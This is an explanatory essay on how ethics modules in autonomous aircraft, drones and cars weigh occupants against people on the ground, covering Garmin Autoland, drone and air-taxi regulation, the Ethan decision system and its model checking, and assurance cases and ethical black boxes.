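Garmin says Autoland considers distance, fuel, weather, wind, terrain, obstacles and the runway's length and surface. The criteria the company has published don't include the number of people living under the approach. This probably matters little in the emergencies Autoland was designed for, because the pilot is incapacitated but the aircraft still works. NASA's formula would also give little weight to the houses below when the chance of losing control is very low. Autoland's criteria would be much harder to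 defend if it had to land a failing aircraft.

Autoland completed its first landing in a real emergency on December 20, 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado, and the system took over. According to the operator, the pilots had put on oxygen masks and were able to fly, but they let the system continue because of the icing, cloud and mountains. It landed the plane at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. The pilots still had the authority to take back control, but chose to leave the decisions to the software.

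After an engine failure, Garmin's Smart Glide looks for an airport within gliding range and steers towards it, but the pilot has to make the landing. If no runway is within reach, the pilot still chooses between a road, a field and a river. Certified systems for light aircraft therefore leave people to handle the emergency in which the interests of occupants and people on the ground are most likely to conflict.

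### Drones and the people below

A drone, like an empty car, should take any damage that protects someone outside it. Regulators have largely based their rules on this principle. The European Union's rules protect "uninvolved persons," people who are not taking part in the flight or do not know its safety instructions. Under one common set of conditions, a drone must stay 30 meters from them. Even the lightest drones may not fly over crowds.

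The American rules include something close to a third-party cap, which limits how badly a drone can hurt any one person, however useful the flight is. To fly over people, a drone must either weigh no more than 0.55 pounds or meet a limit on the injury it could cause. In the stricter of the two injury categories, it must cause less injury than a rigid object striking with 11 foot-pounds of energy, roughly the energy of a two-pound weight that has fallen five and a half feet.

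For riskier flights, European authorities use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment. A flight's grade depends on the drone's size and speed and on how many people are below, and higher grades require more safeguards. The target is no more than about one death on the ground per million flight hours.

An average of this kind doesn't limit what an aircraft may do once something has failed. If a drone has to make a forced landing once in 100,000 hours, the target allows an average of 0.1 deaths on the ground per forced landing. If better engines make forced landings ten times rarer, the target allows an average of one death per landing. A manufacturer could meet the target with excellent engines and a planner that doesn't account for people on the ground. Protecting them in an emergency would require a separate rule for the landing itself.

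American rules for commercial rocket launches limit both the total risk to the public and the risk to any one member of it. The expected number of serious injuries and deaths may not exceed one per 10,000 launches, and no individual may face more than a one-in-a-million risk from a launch. These limits would not transfer directly to a forced landing, where the danger has already arisen, but they show that a regulator can write a cap on third-party risk into law.

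### Air taxis

Pilotless air taxis combine the difficult features of the other cases because they carry passengers over cities and nobody on board can choose a landing site. China certified the design of the two-seat EHang EH216-S in October 2023 and licensed the first two companies to operate it in March 2025. In the United States, the Boeing subsidiary Wisk is developing a four-seat air taxi that flies itself, and each supervisor on the ground may oversee several aircraft.

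Regulators try to prevent the conflict through redundancy. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires vertical-takeoff aircraft that carry paying passengers or fly over built-up areas to be able to continue to a safe landing after a critical failure. It also limits catastrophic failures to about one in a billion flight hours. If manufacturers meet these requirements, forced landings among buildings will be extremely rare. Until fleets have flown far more, the failure rate will be estimated from analysis and tests, and a planner will still need instructions for cases the analysis missed.

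*Comprehensive risk assessment and utilization for contingency management of future AAM system* describes one approach to such instructions. One map estimates the probability of an emergency. If that probability exceeds a threshold, a second map helps to choose a landing zone from a list stored on board, which includes secure and non-secure zones. Agreeing on the zones in advance would give cities and residents a chance to object before an aircraft needs one.

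The drone rules call for sacrificing the aircraft, while a pilot may decide as the emergency demands. An air taxi cannot simply follow the drone rules, because that would treat its passengers as cargo. The pilot's authority does not carry over either, because a supervisor on the ground is in no danger and may have no better view than the software. Buying a ticket does not amount to consent to being sacrificed, as Germany's constitutional court held of airline passengers in 2006.

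The Space Shuttle is a precedent for protecting the public at the expense of the people on board. Its boosters carried explosive charges that an Air Force safety officer could set off by radio if the vehicle headed for a populated area, even with the crew inside. The officer used them in 1986 to destroy the two boosters after *Challenger* had already broken apart. Unlike someone taking an air taxi to the airport, the astronauts knew of the charges and had volunteered for an exceptionally dangerous job.

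An occupant weight of 1 with a cap for people on the ground would suit air taxis better than either starting point. The cap could be stricter than for cars, because the people below have even less to do with the danger, but it should have an exception for when applying it would kill many more people on board than it would save on the ground. The aviation authority would have to set these numbers when it certifies the aircraft, because nobody on board will be able to set them later.

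### What aviation professionals were asked

EASA has surveyed aviation professionals about the ethics of AI, but not about the choice between occupants and third parties. Berlenga (2025), in *Ethics for AI in Aviation*, reports the results from 231 respondents to the survey, which closed in January 2024. They rated eight imagined uses of AI from 1 to 7 for comfort, trust and acceptance. The overall average was 4.4, slightly above the scale's midpoint of 4, and trust had the lowest average, at 4.28.

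The eight scenarios covered monitoring a pilot's body for signs of overload, automatic help with aborted landings, aircraft maintenance, assigning airlines to terminals, assigning crews to flights, speech recognition, skill loss among air traffic controllers, and controllers working alongside AI. None of them involved a choice between protecting the people on board and protecting people on the ground.

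The aborted landing scenario came closest because the software could take control from the pilots and begin the climb. It scored 4.46 overall and 4.27 for acceptance, so respondents were nearly neutral about software overriding a pilot even in a standard maneuver normally meant to make everyone safer. They might be less willing to accept an override that sent the aircraft to a more dangerous landing site to protect strangers, but the survey cannot confirm that.

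In one scenario, respondents also said who should be responsible when a person and an AI system work together. They assigned the largest share of responsibility, 34%, to the organization that deploys the system and the smallest, 13%, to the person using it. For accountability, the figures were 39% and 6%. These results fit poorly with rules that make the pilot the final authority. If people in the industry expect the operator to answer for what the software does, the operator will want a say in how the software ranks landing sites, and the pilot's authority may become a formality.

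The respondents were mostly senior professionals, about 80% of them men, and all had some connection with AI. Few people who live under a flight path would have qualified. EASA said it planned a second survey, of the general public, and could use it to ask people under flight paths where a failing aircraft should land.

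## Building the override and checking that it works

After someone sets the weight, the cap or the order of priorities, engineers have to build an ethics module that applies it. An authority that certifies an air taxi also needs a way to check whether the module does so, because very few forced landings will ever test it.

Ethan ranks an uncrewed aircraft's plans by the principles they would break. It is a useful example because its designers published its decision rule and their attempts to check it.

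### How Ethan chooses a plan

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues describe the first version, which works as follows:

1. The aircraft normally follows a library of ordinary plans that obey the rules of the air. The designers assume that these plans are ethical.
2. If no ordinary plan applies, or the aircraft has tried one without success, the decision program asks a separate planner for new ones. It sends the planner the current goal and the ethical principles that matter in that phase of the flight.
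3. The planner returns several plans, each labeled with the principles it might breach.
4. The program compares the labels, picks the least bad plan and carries it out.
5. If that plan fails as well, the program sets it aside and picks the least bad of the rest.

The phase of flight matters because moving ten meters to the left may be harmless in the air but hit someone when the aircraft is on the ground.

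Dennis and colleagues wrote the plans and labels for each scenario by hand instead of building a general planner. Their tests therefore cover the choice between labeled plans but not the labeling, which would probably be the harder task in a real aircraft.

The program's ethical policy is a finite set of principles, ranked by how bad a breach would be. Two principles may share a rank. To compare two plans, the program ignores the breaches they have in common, as Dennis explains in the lecture slides *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*. The plan with the most serious remaining breach is worse. If the most serious breaches are equally bad, the plan with more breaches is worse.

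In one scenario in the first version, an aircraft is low on fuel and cannot find a safe place to land. A higher number means a more serious breach.

| Plan | Principles it might breach |
|---|---|
| Field with power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people | People (5), low-flying rule (2) |
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

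The aircraft lands on the road. The field with people has the gravest breach, and no number of lesser breaches elsewhere can outweigh it. The field with power lines has both of the road's breaches and two more.

The labels show whether a plan might breach a principle, but not how likely or how serious the breach would be. A 1% chance of hitting one person therefore counts the same as the certain death of three.

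### What model checking proved

The team used model checking to check Ethan. In this formal verification method, software explores every possible run of a program within a defined model and tests whether a stated property always holds. A later version of the landing scenario has four sites and the four principles already described, which protect people, animals, the aircraft and property. Landing in an empty field breaches none of them. Landing on an empty public road or in a field with power lines breaches the property principle, and landing in a field with people breaches the people principle.

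The check covered all 15 combinations in which at least one site was available. It confirmed that the aircraft would land on the road only if the empty field was not available, and that its other choices also followed the order of priority. With these simpler labels, the road and the field with power lines tie, whereas the longer list of principles in the low-fuel scenario had ranked one above the other.

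Dennis lists two other ways the team varied the scenarios. In one, the plans had no names and the checker tried every combination of breaches. In the other, the plans and their breaches were fixed, but any plan could succeed or fail. The first version used this last method for an encounter with an oncoming aircraft that kept matching the uncrewed aircraft's turns. For each property, the checker explored 54 states in 21 to 25 seconds on a desktop computer. It showed that if the chosen plan breached a principle, every untried alternative breached one at least as important.

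This result is strong but covers only a small part of the system. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) describes the aircraft as choosing the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs." A belief here is a statement stored in the program, such as "the beach is empty." If a camera misses the sunbathers and the planner labels the beach as empty, the aircraft may land on them even though the proof still holds.

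### Adding the people on board

The aircraft in these scenarios carried nobody, so none of Ethan's principles concerns occupants. To use Ethan on a passenger aircraft, a designer would have to add a principle against harming the people on board and decide where it ranks. If it ranked above the principle about people on the ground, occupants would come strictly first, and if below, people on the ground would.

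In the three-site example, the aircraft would land in the river, the site with the most expected deaths, wherever the occupants ranked. Every site carries some risk to the two occupants and so breaches the new principle, but only the road and the field also breach the principle about people on the ground.

A designer could avoid this by counting a breach only when someone's risk exceeds 10%. Landing on the road would then breach only the principle about people on the ground, since each of them faces a 20% risk. Landing in the field or the river would breach only the principle about occupants, who face a 15% risk in the field and a 40% risk in the river. If occupants ranked first, the aircraft would land on the road. If people on the ground ranked first, the field and the river would tie, although the river is much more dangerous. Breaking that tie would require comparing the actual risks,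 so a ranking of principles still needs numbers like those in a weighted cost function.

### The house that would not evacuate

A legislature or a panel of citizens might read a list of principles, agree with all of them and still approve a module that does something they would never accept. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* gives an example from a program for a smart home that could switch on the lights and start an evacuation. The program followed the doctrine of double effect, which its designers had written as five conditions:

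1. The action itself must not have a negative value.
2. None of its intended consequences may have a negative value.
3. At least one intended consequence must have a positive value.
4. No negative consequence may be the means to a positive one.
5. The values of all the consequences must add up to more than zero.

The designers gave people's safety a value of 10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. When a fire broke out at night, they expected the program to switch on the lights and evacuate the house, for a total of 9.

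The program ruled this out under the fourth condition. The lights let people see, so they could leave and be safe. Because the light had a negative value and was a means to their safety, the program treated it as a harm used for a good end. Evacuating in the dark would not have helped, because nobody could see the way out. By day, the house could have evacuated everyone without breaking that condition.

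Switching on the lights also fails the second condition under the published values, because light is an intended consequence with a value of −1. The paper discusses only the fourth condition, which suggests that even specialists can easily overlook what a set of conditions implies.

The designers disagreed at first about the solution, but they now lean towards giving the negative value to the use of electricity instead of to the light. Having the lights on uses electricity, but that use doesn't help anyone to see, so it isn't a means to the rescue.

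A car could have the same fault. Suppose its module assigns −1 to jolting the passenger and 10 to saving a pedestrian. If hard braking jolts the passenger and the designer models the jolt as the means of stopping, the module rules out braking. A member of parliament who had approved the principle against using people as a means would probably not expect this result.

Checking that the program follows its rule would not reveal the problem, because the smart home applied the doctrine as written. Its designers also had to test for outcomes they were sure were right, such as the house always evacuating in a fire, day or night. An ethics module for a car needs similar tests, including some cases where every reasonable person would give the same answer. If the module fails one of those, its answers in disputed cases deserve little trust.

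### When the road may be empty

A module can also follow a good rule and cause extra deaths because the information it receives is wrong. In the three-site example, the aircraft leaves the road for the field to spare three people. Suppose the three are present only with probability *q*, and that they are either all there or all absent. The expected total deaths are then:

- road: 0.10 + 0.60*q*
- field: 0.32

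The override reduces expected deaths only if 0.10 + 0.60*q* exceeds 0.32, which requires *q* to be above about 0.37. If *q* is 0.30, expected deaths are 0.28 for the road and 0.32 for the field. If the road is certainly empty, the override more than triples expected deaths, from 0.10 to 0.32, and nearly all the added risk falls on the occupants.

The threshold depends on the occupant weight *w*. In general, the field ranks higher when *q* is greater than (0.20*w* + 0.02) / 0.60.

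| Occupant weight | Minimum chance that people are on the road |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 30% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 70% |

A 10% cap on the risk to each third party gives another threshold. Each person on the road faces a risk of 20% multiplied by *q*, so the cap excludes the road only when *q* is above 50%. If *q* is 40%, the aircraft would land on the road, although landing in the field would be expected to kill fewer people.

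Ethan cannot represent *q*. Its planner must label the road as either a danger to people or not, so whoever writes the labeling software chooses the threshold, perhaps without realizing it. A cautious programmer might label the road as dangerous whenever there is a 5% chance that someone is there. At a weight of 1, that threshold would send the occupants to the field in many cases where the road is the better choice.

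Forced landings are too rare to reveal errors in the detection software's estimates of where people are. A manufacturer could instead run the software on ordinary flights, without letting it control the aircraft, and compare its estimates with photographs of the ground. Of the roads it gives a 40% chance of having people on them, about 40% should have people on them.

### Overrides that come too late

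A correct decision is useless if the vehicle can no longer carry it out. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes an experiment with small wheeled robots. One robot had to reach a target while others, standing in for humans, moved towards a hole. The first robot simulated the result of each action it could take. If it predicted that a "human" would fall, it could leave its route and get in the way, which made the "human" turn aside.

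When there was one "human," the robot rescued it every time. When there were two, the robot saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. The result depended partly on which "human" moved first and whether the robot had time to reach both.

Dennis and colleagues then rebuilt the experiment as a program on a grid of 25 squares so they could check every run. They proved that if the robot believed a "human" was in danger and had a safe path to them, that "human" never fell. But one of the two "humans" still fell in some runs, which the override rule did not cover because the robot could no longer help. A "human" had to take at least one step before the robot could detect the danger, and by then the robot had moved to the far corner, with the hole between them.

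A gliding aircraft can also lose reachable landing sites while a slow planner is calculating. If the aircraft records when it first detected the danger, when the module intervened and which sites it could reach at each moment, an investigator can check whether a better site went out of range during the calculation.

An override can also use up time the vehicle needs for something else. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) simulates a rescue vehicle that is ordered to save a man named John but passes close to another victim, Sheila. One version of the software turns aside for Sheila and reaches John too late. It scores the situation immediately after picking her up, so missing John's deadline later does not count against the detour. Another version first checks whether it can still reach John in time, and refuses the detour if it can't.

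An aircraft needs a similar check. Turning towards the field may put the road out of reach, which matters if the field turns out to be full of cattle. Before overriding, the module should compare both the landing sites and the options that would remain after each turn.

### Risks counted twice and priorities changed

Double counting can change the occupant weight without anyone editing it. Menon and Alexander, in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, warn that engineers may count some risks twice when hazards depend on one another. Suppose a designer sets an occupant weight of 1.5, but the planner's cost for crash damage already includes the occupants' deaths. The effective weight is then 3. In the three-site example, the road ranks above the field at any weight above 2.9, so the mistake would send the aircraft to the road.

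A tester can check whether the software counts occupants twice by changing one input at a time. Raising the risk to each of two occupants by one percentage point should add 1.5 × 0.02, or 0.03, to the score. If it adds 0.06, the software is counting them twice.

Lists of principles can have the same fault. In Ethan's low-fuel scenario, hitting a power line breaches both the principle about infrastructure and the one about objects on the ground. The overlap didn't affect the choice, because the field with power lines also put the aircraft at risk, so the road would have been chosen anyway. Dennis and Fisher propose a design that could make such overlaps easier to notice. Separate components each assess one ethical feature, such as safety or privacy, and a central component makes the decision.

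Someone might also change the priorities, by accident or on purpose. Even a small change could be dangerous, as a scenario in the first published description of Ethan shows. An uncrewed aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up on a runway. It can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of the airport staff, or continue towards an aircraft with people on board. The text ranks hitting that aircraft as the most serious breach and damage to the uncrewed aircraft as the least serious, but the printed program lists the four ranks in reverse. Under the paper's comparison rule, the uncrewed aircraft would then continue towards the aircraft with people on board.

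The listing may contain a misprint, since the paper reports that the aircraft turned left as intended. But a check that the program always picks the least bad plan according to its own ranking would pass with the numbers in either order. A scenario test would catch the mistake, because everyone agrees that the aircraft should hit the lights. Manufacturers should repeat such tests after every update, including updates supposedly unrelated to ethics.

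### Reconsidering a path that no longer fits

Ethan looks for new plans when the ordinary ones run out or fail, but a car may also need to reconsider a plan that is still working. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) presents a component that monitors how well a car's behavior fits the reasons of the people it affects. If the fit becomes poor, the component triggers the planner to find another path.

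The ethics component was tested in a simulation in which a car follows a slow cyclist on a narrow road and can overtake only by crossing into the oncoming lane. The component gives the policymaker, the cyclist and the driver each a score between 0 and 1. The policymaker's score falls when the car leaves its lane. The cyclist's score falls when the car comes within 8 meters, and also when it stays that close for more than 5 seconds. The driver's score falls after 10 seconds within 12 meters of the cyclist, because the driver wants to go faster. If any score drops below 0.7, the planner must make a new plan, and it may then treat the oncoming lane as less of an obstacle.

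| | Without the component | With the component |
|---|---|---|
| Car's behavior | Stays behind the cyclist | Overtakes after a new plan at 11.5 seconds |
| Time to reach the goal | 35 seconds | 18 seconds |
| Driver's score | Falls to zero | Recovers to 1 after overtaking |
| Cyclist's score | Fluctuates and declines | Drops during the pass, then recovers to 1 |
| Policymaker's score | Stays high | Drops during the pass, then recovers to 1 |

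The component worked as designed in a single simulated scenario, but the driver's impatience triggered the change. The cyclist benefited from no longer having a car close behind, but the car passed close to them. Since all three scores have the same threshold, the component can respond to a passenger's lost time as readily as to a cyclist's danger. An ethics module that used it would need a separate limit on the risk to the cyclist.

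The thresholds are also ethics settings. With the constants used in the test, the policymaker's score stays at or above 0.7 until the car is about 1.8 meters over the center line. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that simple thresholds cannot capture how human drivers judge situations such as oncoming traffic or poor visibility on a hill.

The component also doesn't choose the new path. *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026), a later dissertation, adds a stage that scores candidate paths against people's reasons and selects one. A designer could instead combine the trigger with a ranking like Ethan's, so that one component triggers reconsideration and another selects the action.

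A third design adjusts the planner's action instead of replacing it. Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, propose a filter that minimizes the size of the adjustment squared plus a penalty for any breach that remains. Suppose a car is about to pass a cyclist at 1.3 meters where the law requires 1.5. If it moves *x* meters further away, the filter minimizes:

*x*² + *p* × (0.2 − *x*)

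Here *p* is the strength of the penalty, and the best adjustment is *p*/2, up to the full 0.2 meters. With a *p* of 0.2, the car moves only 0.1 meters and still passes too close. It gives the cyclist the full 1.5 meters only if *p* is at least 0.4. This kind of filter is therefore a poor way to enforce a legal minimum, which should be a fixed limit. The filter's running total of breaches is more useful, because it would reveal a car that passes every cyclist slightly too closely even if no single pass looked serious.

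### What outsiders can check

Few people outside a company can read its source code, and a proof about the decision program wouldn't answer their questions about the rest of the system. An assurance case can bring the evidence together in a structured argument, in which a manufacturer makes specific claims about a system, supports each with evidence and explains why the evidence is enough. Engineers already use assurance cases for safety, and Menon and Alexander adapted the principles behind British military ones to ethics. The table gives their five main claims in simplified form, with invented evidence for an air taxi.

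| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The engineers followed a suitable professional code | Audit records that show who chose the settings and why |
| The ethical rule is clear and suits the place where the vehicle will operate | The occupant weight, the cap and the results of a public consultation |
| The design keeps the intention of the rule | A record that links the cap to the software that enforces it |
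| The vehicle follows the rule | Proofs and scenario tests, including one in which the road turns out to be empty |
| The company finds and corrects conflicts that emerge later | Reviews of overrides after every software update |

The third claim also requires the company to explain which risks it increased to reduce others. British law requires companies to reduce a system's overall risk as far as is reasonably practicable, but several designs that divide the risk differently can meet that standard. Menon and Alexander argue that the public should know which division a developer chose. They say a company that puts passengers' safety ahead of pedestrians' should tell both groups.

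The method had not yet been tried on a real vehicle. An assurance case is also the manufacturer's own argument, and a well-written one can make thin evidence look convincing. A regulator should give someone independent access to the same data and have them try to refute the argument.

After a crash, investigators need to know what the software did and why. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) give the example of a car that breaks the speed limit, either because it has the wrong limit stored in its memory or because it calculated that speeding was the only way to avoid an accident. A recording of the car's speed would be the same in either case.

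Dennis and Fisher mention a proposal for an "ethical black box," a recorder from which investigators could reconstruct such decisions. For an override, it would need to store:

- every option the planner produced, with its estimated risk to each person
- the planner's first choice and the module's final choice
- the weight, cap and priorities in force at that moment
- the time of each step

With this record and the published settings, an outsider could repeat the calculation. If the company has published a weight of 1 and the record contains the risks from the three-site example, the aircraft should have landed in the field. If it landed on the road instead, either the company had changed the setting or something else in the software overrode it.

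The company must not be able to alter the record or the settings afterwards. With every update, it could send the regulator a digital fingerprint of the settings, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. The regulator could then detect a change without receiving the rest of the software. Ethan's designers preferred to hide the ranking of principles from the planner. Hiding it from another piece of software may sometimes make sense, but the people who bear the risk should be able to see it.

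Even a complete record includes only the options the planner considered. If the planner never generated a field as a possible landing site, the record would show a choice between a road and a river, and the road would look like the right choice. An investigator therefore needs independent software to search the same map for the sites the aircraft could have reached.
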